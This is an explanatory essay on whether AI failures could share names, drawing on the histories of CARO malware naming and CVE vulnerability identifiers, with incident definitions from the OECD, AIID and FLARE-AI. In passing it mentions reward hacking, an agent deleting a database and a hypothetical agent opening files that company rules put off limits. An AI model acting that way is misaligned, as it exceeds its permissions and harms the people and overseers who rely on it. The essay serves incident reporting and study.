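# Shared names for AI failures and incidents: what malware names and vulnerability identifiers show

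## What a naming scheme does: identifiers, class names and report formats

A naming scheme is an agreed way of labelling things, so that people who have never spoken to each other can tell when they mean the same thing. AI developers have no shared scheme for failures. When an AI system gives a user dangerous advice, leaks private data or deletes files it should not have touched, each person who reports the failure chooses their own words for it.

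Computer security has faced this naming problem twice. Antivirus companies never agreed on common names for malware (viruses, worms and other hostile programs), but the industry does share one list of numbers for vulnerabilities (software weaknesses that attackers exploit), called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The two histories are evidence on whether AI failures can have common names, and on which kind of name could work.

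Someone who reads failure reports from several AI developers wants to know whether any two describe the same event and, if not, whether they describe the same kind of failure. Treating reports of the same event as separate events inflates the count. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of harms and near harms involving AI, held more than 2,000 reports by late 2022, but *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) puts the number of incidents behind them at a little over 300. Counting each report as a separate incident would have overstated the total by a factor of six or seven.

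The same confusion arises with flaws that have not yet harmed anyone. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, describes researchers who found flaws affecting several developers' models and had to report to each developer separately, on forms that asked for different things. The paper reports little evidence that developers pass such reports on to competitors. Five companies can therefore record one flaw under five descriptions, and an outsider who later saw all five would have no quick way of knowing that they described the same flaw.

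The usual remedy on offer is "a common taxonomy", a phrase that runs together three different tools:

- An **identifier** is a unique label for one thing, with no information in it about what kind of thing it is. CVE-2021-44228 is an identifier. Readers use it to check that they are all talking about the same vulnerability.
- A **class name** is a label for a kind of thing, which many cases can share: "worm", say, or "reward hacking" (an AI system's getting a high score without doing the task its designers had in mind). A taxonomy, strictly speaking, is an organised set of class names with rules for assigning cases to them.
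- A **report format** is a list of fields that a report must or may fill in, such as the date, the system, its version and the harm.

### One vulnerability, five labels

In December 2021 news broke of a vulnerability in Log4j, a Java library from the Apache Software Foundation that a huge number of programs use to write their logs. An attacker who could get the right text into a log message could make the machine load and run code from a server the attacker chose. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* gives an estimate that 10 percent of all digital assets were vulnerable.

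LunaSec, the security company that coined the nickname, called the vulnerability "LogJam" in its first post. A GitHub user, shoeper, pointed out in *LogJam* that another vulnerability, CVE-2015-4000, already had that name, and LunaSec switched to "Log4Shell". The old name was still in use days later, when the Australian computer emergency response team put both names in the title of a blog post, AusCERT's *Log4Shell-Logjam Overview* (2021). A cheat sheet for defenders, *Log4Shell log4j vulnerability (CVE-2021-44228 / CVE-2021-45046)*, listed "LogJam" under misnomers. A nickname is easy to remember and to say in a meeting, but nobody checks it for collisions or has the job of defining what it covers.

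The CVE number gives people a stable way to refer to the flaw. The official record, *CVE-2021-44228* (2021), from MITRE, the non-profit that runs the list, dates the number to 26 November, two weeks before the record became public on 10 December. The people working on the problem therefore had a label for it before the public had a nickname. The number has also stayed the same through several revisions to the description. An early description in the change log of the US National Vulnerability Database, NVD's *CVE-2021-44228*, covers Log4j versions up to 2.14.1. Apache later extended the range to 2.15.0, the release that had switched off the dangerous behaviour by default, and then excluded three security releases. Anyone who had filed the problem under its number did not have to refile it after these changes.

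The sources assign different class names to Log4Shell. Security specialists sort vulnerabilities by the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that programmers make. Apache gave Log4Shell three CWE classes: deserialization of untrusted data, uncontrolled resource consumption and improper input validation. INCIBE's *CVE-2021-44228* (2021), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists only improper input validation. Sophos' *Log4Shell explained* treats that class as the primary cause and describes it as placing too much trust in data from outsiders. Recorded Future's *CVE-2021-44228* (2021) omits improper input validation and adds another class, CWE-917.

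A class name lets a reader find every case of one kind, or check whether that kind is becoming more common. But a researcher counting input-validation mistakes would include Log4Shell using INCIBE's data and miss it using Recorded Future's, even though both organisations use the same taxonomy and agree on the vulnerability's identifier.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of each vulnerability out of 10, so that defenders with many to patch know where to start. Apache entered only the word "critical" in the record. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the score of 10.0, on the grounds that an attacker could strike over a network, with little difficulty, and without an account or any action by the victim. INCIBE's page, last modified in February 2026, lists the score under the newer CVSS version 4.0 as "pending analysis". A score is a judgement made under one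 version of the scoring rules, and it can change, or be missing, while the vulnerability stays the same.

The record follows a report format, with fields for a title, a description, the product and versions concerned, the weakness classes, a credit (to Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud's security team) and references. An administrator can compare the version field with what is running on a server. The references include advisories from other organisations, such as Debian's DSA-5020, the CERT Coordination Center's VU#930724, Fedora's FEDORA-2021-f0f501d01f and one from Cisco with a longer label. Each organisation kept its own label, but the record collects them under one number, so it also works as an alias map, a table of which names from different organisations refer to the same thing.

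### Agreement on one, disagreement on the rest

Some AI reporting already uses one of these tools without the others. The AI Incident Database (AIID) gives each incident a number but allows several taxonomies to be applied to it. AIID's *Taxonomy Policy* sets terms for accepting outside taxonomies, which should only "ideally" be mappable to other major ones. AIID's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* explains how incidents are classified under one of these, the harm taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Two annotators classify every incident independently before peer review, and the incident number ensures that both are classifying the same incident. Independent classification is useful only if two careful people can classify the same incident differently.

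Having report forms does not ensure common class names either. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Fields for the same information, such as the type of harm, often had different lists of options. Even if everyone used the same form, two reports of one event would remain separate unless somebody matched them and gave them a common identifier.

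A shared definition of "incident" does not give individual incidents shared identifiers. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026), a technical specification from the European standards body ETSI, repeats almost word for word the definitions of "incident" and "hazard" from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It also states that existing AI incident repositories have no common discovery mechanism and do not interoperate.

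### Words for what goes wrong

"Flaw" is the broadest of the basic terms. Longpre and colleagues define it as conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw need not have caused any harm. For example, a customer-service chatbot that will reveal other people's addresses if asked in the right way has a flaw from launch, even if nobody has asked yet.

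A hazard is a condition or event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A vulnerability is a weakness in software or its configuration that an attacker can exploit. *FLARE-AI* defines both terms in practically the same way, as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident", and distinguishes them by profession, with safety engineers saying "hazard" and security professionals saying "vulnerability". The more useful distinction is that a hazard, unlike a vulnerability, can cause harm without an attacker.

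An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Vendors use the term loosely. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to disregard marketing and apply the agent label only where there is evidence of consequential, multi-step action through tools, permissions or delegated authority, not just access to tools.

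Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of something its developers or users did not intend. Using the term, unlike the others, means making a claim about why something happened. An investigator can establish that an agent wiped a database without knowing whether the cause was a faulty script, a vague instruction or an unintended goal. AIID's guide tells editors to leave speculative motives out of incident descriptions. That is sensible for a database based largely on published reports, but as a result, searching those descriptions will not reliably find the misalignment cases.

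"Incident" gives the most trouble, because everyone uses it and the main definitions disagree about whether harm must have occurred.

The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it leads to harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A near miss, which could have led to such harm but did not, is a hazard. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) uses the same wording, as does the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which covers its tracker of news stories.

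AIID also counts near harm, and it accepts allegations without its editors ruling on whether every claim is true. The guide defines near harm narrowly. The AI system must have helped start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system must have stopped that chain. *FLARE-AI* defines incidents to include real-world events resulting in "harm, loss, or policy violations", so a policy violation can be enough even if nobody is hurt.

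Three cases show how much the definitions differ. The first two come from AIID's guide, and the third is hypothetical. The entries in the OECD and *FLARE-AI* columns come from applying the published definitions to these cases.

| Case | OECD | AIID | *FLARE-AI* definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power | Hazard | Incident (near harm) | Incident if it broke a policy, otherwise hazard |
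| A robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Usually not an incident | Incident if it broke a policy, otherwise hazard |
| An agent opens files that company rules put off limits, and no harm or near harm follows | Hazard at most | Not an incident | Incident |

Even a single project can use the word "incident" inconsistently. The first question on the *FLARE-AI* form is whether the flaw has already caused an incident of harm, such as harm to people, rights, property or infrastructure. Someone reporting the agent in the last row would probably answer no, and the form would then classify the case as a non-incident even though it fits the project's own definition of an incident.

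*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025 and adopted a working definition that, like AIID's, includes near misses. Incident totals from the OECD and AIID are not comparable until someone separates out the near misses, and neither total measures how often AI systems broke their rules.

### What the answer turns on

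Whether AI failures can have shared names depends first on what counts as one item. This can be unclear even in software, as Log4Shell shows. Apache's first fix was incomplete in certain non-default configurations, and NVD's *CVE-2021-45046* records the remaining problem under its own number. The defenders' cheat sheet puts both numbers under the nickname Log4Shell. Whether that makes one vulnerability or two depends on a counting rule, which decides whether a report gets a new identifier or belongs under an existing one. AI will need such a rule for harder cases, such as deciding whether a trick that gets round the safeguards of five companies' models is one flaw or five.

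Someone also has to assign names and scores. Apache assigned the number for Log4Shell, a vulnerability in its own product. LunaSec chose the nickname, and CISA supplied the score. When a flaw affects several developers' models, it is not obvious who should do this, and the developers may not agree that it is a flaw.

Cisco and Debian kept their own advisory numbers, but anyone who had to act on the vulnerability still gained from knowing its CVE number. Its entry in the National Vulnerability Database includes an order for US government agencies, where an update exists, to install it or take the affected software off the network. An agency checking whether it had complied could look up one number instead of each vendor's label. It is much less clear what an AI company would gain by putting a shared number on its own failure, particularly if outsiders could then match it to the same failure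 in a competitor's product.

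## Malware names: why antivirus companies never agreed

*Current Status of the CARO Malware Naming Scheme*, a 2005 paper by the antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev, tells of a user whose antivirus scanners reported five viruses on her machine: Kampana, Telefonica, Telecom, Antitel and Spanish. She had only one virus, for which the makers of her scanners had five names. When she removed it with one product, the others stopped reporting it, and she concluded that the remaining four viruses were hiding. Bontchev had helped design the CARO scheme in 1991, and his paper explains why it had not put an end to such cases.

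Inconsistent names confused experts too. Andrew Lee, an independent researcher writing in the trade magazine Virus Bulletin in May 2004, admitted telling a closed mailing list that one company could not yet detect the new virus W32/Bagle.b, when the company was detecting it as W32/Tanx.a. Different scanners could also give different viruses the same name, so if a user asked about "MyDoom.D", an expert could not say what it did without seeing a sample. The user might be unable to send one if the infected file was a confidential document.

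### The schemes that came before

CARO, the Computer Antivirus Research Organization, took up the problem at a meeting in 1991. It was a club of individuals rather than a trade body. Skulason (1994), in *CARO*, describes a group with no fees or charter whose members met to drink beer and swap virus samples. Three members, Fridrik Skulason, Alan Solomon and Bontchev, formed a naming committee.

Researchers at first named viruses after the places where they found them, such as Jerusalem and Vienna. But viruses began to travel faster than news of their discovery, so people in different countries independently found the same virus and each named it.

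Many viruses make the programs they infect longer. Naming a virus by the number of bytes it adds was unreliable, although it looked more objective because anyone can count them. Some viruses add a varying number of bytes, and unrelated viruses can add the same number. The Russian researcher Nikolai Bezrukov improved on this method by adding letters for the kinds of file a virus infects. Under his scheme, the Cascade virus was RC-1701A. One of the Phoenix viruses has the same properties, so its name would have been something like RC-1701B, although it is unrelated to Cascade.

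Researchers who named viruses after their behaviour described it differently, so one called a virus Bouncing Ball and another called the same virus Ping Pong. Text inside the code gave memorable names, but many viruses contain no text, or only obscenities, and text is very easy to change. FitzGerald (2004), in the mailing-list thread *AV Naming Convention*, imagined a virus that contains the words "I am the FooBar virus". If an amateur changes only this text, to "I am the BarFoo virus", an analyst who knows the original would call the result FooBar.A or FooBar.B, but one who doesn't might well choose BarFoo.A.

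Plain serial numbers would have avoided these problems. Bontchev objects that a number tells people almost nothing about the malware, that two nearly identical variants could have very different numbers, and that users make mistakes when repeating numbers to a support desk. The same objections apply to CVE numbers. These objections are serious only if the name has to describe the malware and be easy to remember, as CARO wanted.

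### The parts of a CARO name

CARO decided to group malware into families by similarity of code and to give each distinct version within a family its own name. A full CARO name is therefore both a class name and an identifier. The format is `type://platform/family.group.length.variant`, with optional modifiers and a comment at the end. Only the family and variant are required.

One virus spread by email, disguised as a picture of the tennis player Anna Kournikova. Its CARO name was virus://VBS/VBSWG.J@mm, which Bontchev explained in Virus Bulletin in July 2004.

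| Part | What it records | In this name |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The kind of malware, such as virus, trojan or backdoor | virus |
| Platform | The system or language that the malware needs | VBS, for Visual Basic Script |
| Family | Malware with similar code | VBSWG, after the kit that generated the virus |
| Group | A cluster of close relatives in a large family (CARO now discourages it) | none |
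| Length | Bytes added to an infected file, mostly for older viruses | none |
| Variant | Letters in order of discovery: A to Z, then AA, AB and so on | J, the tenth |
| Modifiers | Urgent facts, such as how the malware spreads | @mm, for mass mailing |
| Comment | Anything else the company wants to say, after an exclamation mark | none |

The 1991 version had no parts for type or platform. CARO added them in a revision completed in 2002, when scanners were detecting much more than viruses. It left out "worm" as a type because researchers defined the word in at least three incompatible ways. Instead, it classified worms as viruses, and a company that insisted on "worm" could put the word in the comment.

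The public called the virus Anna Kournikova. Researchers had given the construction kit an obscure name, "VBSWG", and forgotten about it because it seemed unremarkable when it appeared. Raiu (2002) reports in *A Virus by Any Other Name* that some companies instead called the virus "SST" because they thought their customers would struggle to remember or pronounce "VBSWG".

### Two correct names for one virus

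In Bontchev's example, one scanner reports a virus as Win32/MyDoom.BQ and another reports the same virus as Win32/MyDoom.ED. Both names follow the CARO rules. The letters number the variants, so one company counts the virus as the 69th variant of MyDoom and the other as the 134th. The rules do not determine which company is right, and both could be wrong. CARO had supplied what Lee calls a naming "convention", which sets out how to construct a name. Lee distinguishes this from "convergence", where everyone uses the same name.

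Bontchev gives six causes for the disagreement:

- **Volume.** By 2005 researchers knew of roughly 250,000 malicious programs, and more than 5,000 new ones often appeared in a month. The CARO committee had been able to settle individual names at conferences only while the total was below about 10,000.
- **Lack of time.** Laboratory staff were too busy adding detection for new malware to discuss what to call it.
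- **Lack of a common standard.** Bontchev believed that the CARO scheme had dealt with this one.
- **No reliable identification.** Analysts had no general tool for establishing that a sample was the same as a program somebody had already named.
- **No reliable classification.** Nor did they have a general tool for finding the known malware that a new program most resembled.
- **No enforcement.** CARO could not make any company use a name, and many members could not even impose one on their own employers.

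A checksum, a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents, can't reliably identify a virus. A polymorphic virus alters its own code each time it copies itself, so two copies of the same virus have different checksums. Malware writers also compressed their programs, often several times, which made files containing identical code look different.

Macro viruses, which infect documents, were an exception. F-VBACRC, a tool for identifying them, included plug-ins from several antivirus companies. Researchers could post its output to a mailing list to check whether they were discussing the same virus without sending it. Another tool, MIRA, listed the ten known macro viruses most similar to a new one, and an analyst then usually had to examine between one and five of them by hand. Bontchev considered identification satisfactory for most macro viruses, which is good evidence that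 a lack of tools contributed to the trouble elsewhere.

### Why analysis had to come first

To choose a CARO family name, an analyst has to establish what the new malware is related to. The analyst first removes any encryption or compression and sets aside the data, leaving only the code. If two viruses infect the same program in fundamentally different ways, they belong to different families. Otherwise the analyst counts the short runs of code, about 12 to 16 bytes long, that the two have in common. Let S(X, Y) be the number of runs of N bytes in X that also occur in Y, and let L be the length of each program. X and Y are related if

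½ × [S(X, Y) / (L(Y) − N + 1) + S(Y, X) / (L(X) − N + 1)] > limit

Each fraction compares the number of matches with the number of possible positions for a run of that length, and the formula averages the two fractions. The limit for counting two viruses as related is usually 0.5 to 0.6, while unrelated viruses tend to score 0.05 or less. Most cases should therefore be clear, but two viruses that score 0.55 would count as related with a limit of 0.5 and unrelated with a limit of 0.6.

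The result can also depend on which other viruses a company has collected. Under Bontchev's rules, two viruses that fail the test still belong in the same family if both are related to a third. A company that has the third virus would put them in one family, while a company that has never seen it could put them in two, and both would be applying the rules correctly.

Few people could classify and name viruses well. In his 2004 article, Bontchev says he could train a new employee to add detection for the simplest new viruses in a couple of days, but learning to classify and name viruses properly took years and hundreds of analysed samples. By then a virus could spread around the world in hours. An antivirus company needed a name before it could publish its detection and description, so whoever was on duty picked one.

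Researchers had an informal rule that if the first person to circulate a sample gave it an acceptable name, that name took priority. The rule broke down when several people sent out the same virus at nearly the same time. Some outsiders suggested a list of names approved in advance, like the one for hurricanes. Bontchev replied that people can recognise a hurricane and it takes days to develop, while nobody can tell at first which new virus will spread. Marketing departments would also want a name from the list for every obscure virus their company found, since the name alone would attract the press.

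Once a company had published a name, it was hard to change. The name was already in press releases, on the website and sometimes in printed manuals. After a change, customers who could no longer find the old name would call during an outbreak to ask why the product had stopped detecting the virus. Some companies had a policy of never renaming anything. FitzGerald describes internal procedures that required a name so early, and used it for so much afterwards, that changing it was almost inconceivable. He expected at least one company to keep using "Beagle" however many others agreed on "Bagle".

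Renaming would not have helped much anyway. FitzGerald points out that the worst confusion came in the first few hours, when administrators were trying to work out whether four names in the news meant four threats or one. A shared name would have been most useful then, but companies were too busy to negotiate one.

### The collection that nobody could run

Botanists can settle an argument about a plant's name by comparing the plant with a reference specimen. In SC Media's *What's In a Name?*, Sarah Gordon of the antivirus company Symantec calls the lack of a similar reference collection for viruses a huge barrier to a proper taxonomy. CARO had no such collection, and its members kept their own, which Skulason said were similar but certainly not identical.

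Bontchev thought a reference collection would need a sizeable team of experts working on it full time. They would have to be independent of the antivirus companies to avoid bias, but practically everyone with the necessary skill already worked for one.

Somebody would then have to decide who could see the collection. If the maintainers admitted anyone who claimed to be a researcher, the samples would end up on the sites where virus writers traded them, but admitting only people they knew would shut out legitimate newcomers.

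The maintainers also couldn't keep the samples to themselves and just tell each submitter the right name. A small company that found a new virus and sent it in would have to wait for an answer, while larger competitors with access to the collection could study the sample and start detecting the virus. The small company would lose its lead by cooperating. A tool that produced reliable identification data would have solved this problem, because the maintainers could have published the data without sharing the malware. Researchers had such a tool for macro viruses but for almost nothing else.

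The WildList Organization, which tracked viruses that were actually spreading, made some progress toward shared names by making a much smaller reference set, WildCore, available to antivirus developers. Gordon welcomed it but noted that nobody could force companies to adopt the names. Bontchev complained that the WildList's maintainers did not follow the prevailing naming standard.

Distrust between competitors cannot fully explain the naming disagreements, however. FitzGerald insisted that most researchers did not compete over samples, and that some had ignored contracts meant to stop them from sharing. The journalist Larry Seltzer likewise observed in *No Solution at Hand for the Malware Naming Mess* (2005) that companies exchanged samples extensively through back channels and still argued during outbreaks about which threats were new.

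### What the companies did adopt

Bontchev said in 2005 that antivirus products used the CARO scheme more than any other, though none followed it completely. Microsoft still says it bases its malware names on the scheme. Its name Trojan:Win32/Gandcrab.AF, for example, means a trojan for 32-bit Windows, in the Gandcrab family, variant AF. That example appears in a comparison of vendors' formats by G DATA, a German antivirus company, and most of the other formats there use similar parts in a different order. Companies have also added to CARO's vocabulary. Microsoft has types for worms and adware, which CARO had declined to include.

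The common syntax makes a name easier to read but does not help much in matching one company's name to another's. According to G DATA, the variant part of the name is now mostly a counter that distinguishes a company's own detection signatures, the patterns its scanner looks for. Some products generate it automatically from the file. Two companies' variant letters can therefore differ even when both have recognised the same malware.

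Companies agreed more on family names than on variant names. Raiu found general agreement on the names of three widespread viruses, Klez, Magistr and SirCam. Seltzer published the names that 25 products gave to one sample from a Bagle outbreak, and 18 of the names included "Bagle" or "Beagle". The variant labels differed, with Kaspersky using ds, Panda EN and Trend Micro DA. Symantec called the sample Trojan.Tooso.Q. F-Prot, the scanner made by Bontchev's employer, reported W32/Mitglieder.FS, a well-formed CARO name that only one other product used.

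### Could they have agreed if they had wanted to?

FitzGerald put much of the blame on the companies. He wrote that too many developers had never understood that most corporate customers used products from several companies, and that the developers' procedures reflected this. He saw this as a bigger problem than information sharing. He thought the most sensible solution was to leave new viruses unnamed until researchers agreed on what to call them, but in another message he doubted that any company would do so without a financial reason.

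Customers said they wanted common names. Lee received 62 valid responses to an informal survey, mostly from researchers and corporate administrators, and 98.4 percent of the respondents thought a standard scheme would be useful. But he expected some companies to go their own way out of pride in having found a virus first, or to spite the others. Seltzer suspected that the largest companies also resisted because common labels would make it easier to see which of them reacted slowly to new threats. That motive is plausible, but he had no direct evidence that anyone acted on it.

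The companies also had a defence. Gordon argued that customers pay mainly for detection and removal, and that identifying every variant exactly takes more work, slows the scanner and makes updates larger. Harley (2010), in *Malware classification and the lovely bones*, went further, saying that harmonising names should not be the industry's top priority. Both worked for antivirus companies, so the argument suited their employers, but it is reasonable for a company to put protection first while a virus is spreading.

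Antivirus companies seem to have disagreed on family names mainly because they lacked the will to agree. Bontchev says that new families were relatively rare and that willing companies usually had time to coordinate, and the agreement on Klez shows that they could. With VBSWG and SST, some companies simply preferred another name. Willingness would not have been enough for variants, because several could appear in a day and, for most malware, nobody had a reliable way to tell whether two laboratories were looking at the same one.

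Agreeing on names then became technically harder, as companies increasingly wrote generic detections, each of which could catch many different programs under one name. Software created many of these detections automatically, and a single program could trigger detections under many names. Bureau and Harley (2008) judged that names had become nearly useless, even for some widespread malware, because matching samples to names was so difficult. Myers (2009), in *Malware without name still malware*, wondered whether naming specific malware was "a dead concept". G DATA's *Malware family naming hell is our own fault* (2021) reports that there was still no common standard, and that no institution had a full list of malware names and their definitions.

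Lee had suggested in 2004 using the name only as a unique identifier, without expecting it to describe the virus. A year later MITRE tried this with Common Malware Enumeration (CME), modelled on CVE.

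## Vulnerability identifiers: a number and a short description

CVE was six years old when MITRE applied its design to malware. CVE grew out of a problem at MITRE, which protected its network with security tools from several companies. Some were scanners, which check computers for known vulnerabilities, and others were intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack. MITRE's security staff wanted to gather all their information on any vulnerability a scanner found, and to work out which tool covered the most vulnerabilities. Both jobs were slow because each tool had its own list of vulnerabilities.

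*Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) illustrates the problem with the Network File System (NFS), which lets computers use files stored on another machine. A scanner called CyberCop had 13 checks for NFS problems. A search of the X-Force database produced 20 results, while the INFILSEC database had 4. Each CyberCop check referred the user to the same six advisories from CERT, the computer emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University. Nobody could tell from these figures how many NFS vulnerabilities there were, or how many each source had missed. X-Force might have covered more vulnerabilities than CyberCop, or it might have split the same ones into more entries.

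The names did not help people match records of the same flaw. One NFS flaw, discovered in 1991, let an attacker reach files by guessing the "handles" the system used to refer to them. X-Force called it "nfs-guess" and CyberCop called it "NFS file handle guessing check". CERT covered it along with other flaws in an advisory titled "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches". To match the three, somebody who knew the subject had to read the descriptions, which could be vague or very long.

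### Why the list came before the taxonomy

Researchers had already proposed several taxonomies of vulnerabilities. Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, showed that an analyst could classify the same two flaws in more than one way under each of three taxonomies. Mann and Christey supported this research but needed their tools to work together immediately.

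Mann and Christey argued that a field can agree on a list long before it agrees on a classification. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier and his colleagues listed the 33 known elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev published his periodic table. Mann and Christey suggested that simple lists like this one let chemists exchange the information that Mendeleev later organised. They also expected their first list to contain mistakes. Zoologists once counted the grizzly, the Kodiak bear and the brown bear as separate species and later merged them, and the list of vulnerabilities could be revised in a similar way.

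Each entry in the proposed list would have only a unique name and a description that distinguished it from the other entries. Even a seemingly simple field like "affected operating system" would have caused trouble. When MITRE tried to record this for its own use, staff could either list every version with every combination of patches, which they had no practical way to test, or choose from four broad platforms, one of which was "Other". They gave up on precise information for the time being. Mann and Christey doubted that a whole industry could agree on a field that one organisation had been unable to record precisely, and warned that a detailed format meant "creating more points over which we can or will disagree".

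MITRE presented the idea at a workshop at Purdue University in January 1999. In his opening remarks, the computer scientist Eugene Spafford urged the security community to standardise vulnerability names, as virus researchers did with virus names. In practice, virus researchers had agreed on common names only some of the time, and MITRE chose a very different kind of name.

Baker, Christey and colleagues (1999), in *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures*, explain that they chose a plain number because a more elaborate name would have started arguments unrelated to keeping a list. CVE-1999-0003, for example, is a flaw in the ToolTalk database server, but the number gives only the year and a place in the list. A new vulnerability could have a provisional number, beginning with "CAN" for "candidate", while CVE's editorial board decided whether to accept it.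 This let people refer to a vulnerability before they had agreed on what it was.

### Sixty-six mappings or twelve

A flaw in phf, an example program for web servers, let outsiders run commands on the machine. In *Developing on the Net, Dealing with Software Vulnerabilities*, Martin lists twelve names that twelve organisations used for it. They include "http_escshellcmd", "#107 – cgi-phf" and "PHF Attacks – Fun and games for the whole family".

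Suppose that each of these organisations has a database and wants to match its entries with everyone else's. Each of n databases has n − 1 others to match, and dividing by two avoids counting every pair twice, so the total number of mappings is

n(n − 1)/2

Linking every pair of twelve databases directly takes 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 mappings. If each organisation instead maps its database to one common list, twelve mappings are enough. A thirteenth database would add twelve mappings under the first method and one under the second. The work is also easier with a common list, because each organisation has to understand only that list and its own database.

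Mann and Christey did not expect the entries to match one to one, so they defined three relations. Two entries are equal if they refer to the same vulnerability. One subsumes the other if it includes that vulnerability and others as well. They intersect if they have some characteristics in common but not all. The paper applies these relations to four sample entries:

| Sample entry | CyberCop check | X-Force entry | CERT advisory |
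|---|---|---|---|
| CE1: NFS file handle guessing | 7009 equals CE1 | 77 equals CE1 | CA-91.21 subsumes CE1 |
| CE2: NFS pcnfsd | 6004 equals CE2 | 415 equals CE2 | CA-96.08 equals CE2 |
| CE3: NFS world export | 7002 equals CE3 | 798 equals CE3 | None |
| CE4: NFS export list over 256 characters | 7013 equals CE4 | 503 equals CE4 | CA-94.02 subsumes CE4 |

CyberCop's check 7002 and X-Force's entry 798 both equal CE3, so they equal each other, and nobody has to compare the two products directly to find this out. Advisory CA-91.21 covers CE1 and something else, and CE1 equals X-Force's entry 77, so the advisory covers more than entry 77.

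Intersections are less useful. If a scanner's entry overlaps with a CVE entry, and that CVE entry overlaps with one in another database, the scanner's entry and the other database's entry may still have nothing in common. Mapping through a list can lose detail in other ways too. For example, two scanners might each have separate checks for the same two default passwords, while CVE has a single entry for default passwords. A direct mapping between the scanners would show which check in one matches which check in the other, but the list shows only that all four checks belong under the same entry. Mann and Christey accepted this loss because the alternative was to maintain all the pairwise mappings, and in their experience the security community was not working on that.

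The method produced results within months. By 28 April 1999, MITRE had a draft list of 663 vulnerabilities, and Baker and colleagues used it to compare two unnamed tools. Tool 2 covered 270 of the vulnerabilities on the list (41 percent), while Tool 1 covered 197 (30 percent). A buyer who counted entries would have preferred Tool 1, which had 340 to Tool 2's 320. The comparison was rough because 100 of Tool 1's entries and 40 of Tool 2's matched nothing on the list, and some of these may have been real vulnerabilities that the draft had missed.

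### What counts as one vulnerability

A list also needs a level of abstraction. An entry could be as broad as "buffer overflow", the error of writing more data into a part of memory than it can hold, which is a class that covers a great many vulnerabilities. It could also be as narrow as a single fault in a single piece of software. Mann and Christey chose a level in between. They had no theory behind the choice and copied existing tools, most of which already had entries at about the level of "NFS file handle guessing".

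That still left room for disagreement about individual cases, so CVE needed counting rules. MITRE's *CVE Content Decisions Overview* reports that the rules were revised many times over a year and a half. They stabilized in early 2001, once MITRE made them depend less on how much information was available about a vulnerability. MITRE conceded that this was not ideal academically but found that it gave repeatable results.

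MITRE's *CVE Abstraction Content Decisions* (2005) discusses a hypothetical program with five bugs. Some are buffer overflows, and the others allow SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query.

| Bug | Type | Input affected | Version affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buffer overflow | X | 1.0 |
| 2 | Buffer overflow | Y | 1.0 |
| 3 | SQL injection | X | 1.0 |
| 4 | SQL injection | Y | 2.0 |
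| 5 | Buffer overflow | Z | 2.0 |

An analyst could reasonably give all five bugs one identifier if they appeared in the same report. Splitting them by type alone or by version alone would give two identifiers, splitting them by input would give three, and treating every bug separately would give five. CVE's rule at the time was to split bugs by type, then by version, and give each resulting group one identifier. Bugs 1 and 2 therefore shared an identifier, and the total was four.

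This rule brought back some of the classification that CVE had tried to avoid, because analysts had to decide whether two bugs were of the same type. HSSEDI's *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), a proposal written for the US Department of Homeland Security, notes that the security community had never agreed on how to define types. Some people defined them by cause, others by impact or method of attack. HSSEDI proposed asking instead whether each vulnerability could be fixed independently of the others. It expected the change to cut the time to assign a number by about 10 percent.

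Independent fixes are now central to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which apply to every organisation that assigns CVE numbers. The main counting rules are:

| Situation | CVE numbers |
|---|---|
| A developer can fix two vulnerabilities independently | Two |
| It is unclear whether the fixes are independent | One |
| One vulnerability depends entirely on another | One |
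| Several products share the same vulnerable code | One |
| Several products have the same weakness but do not share the code, or it is unclear whether they do | One for each product |
| A standard has no secure way to use it | One |
| A standard has a secure way to use it, but some products use it insecurely | One for each vulnerable implementation |
| An incomplete fix leaves some of the problem behind | The existing number or a new one |

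Under these rules, the five bugs get five numbers if the developer can fix each without fixing any of the others. If bugs 1 and 2 both come from one missing length check, a single fix removes both, so they share a number and the total is four. The total is also four if nobody can tell whether those two bugs need separate fixes. Under the last row of the table, the incomplete fix for Log4Shell could receive a second number, as it did, or the original number could cover both problems.

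The rules leave much to judgement. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules*, a security company's commentary on an earlier version, found them still ambiguous for flaws in protocols, frameworks and a product's components from other suppliers. An organisation that cannot clearly decide whether to assign a number should assign one, so that people can discuss the problem. It can merge or split numbers later. When merging, it should consider how widely people already use each number before choosing which to withdraw.

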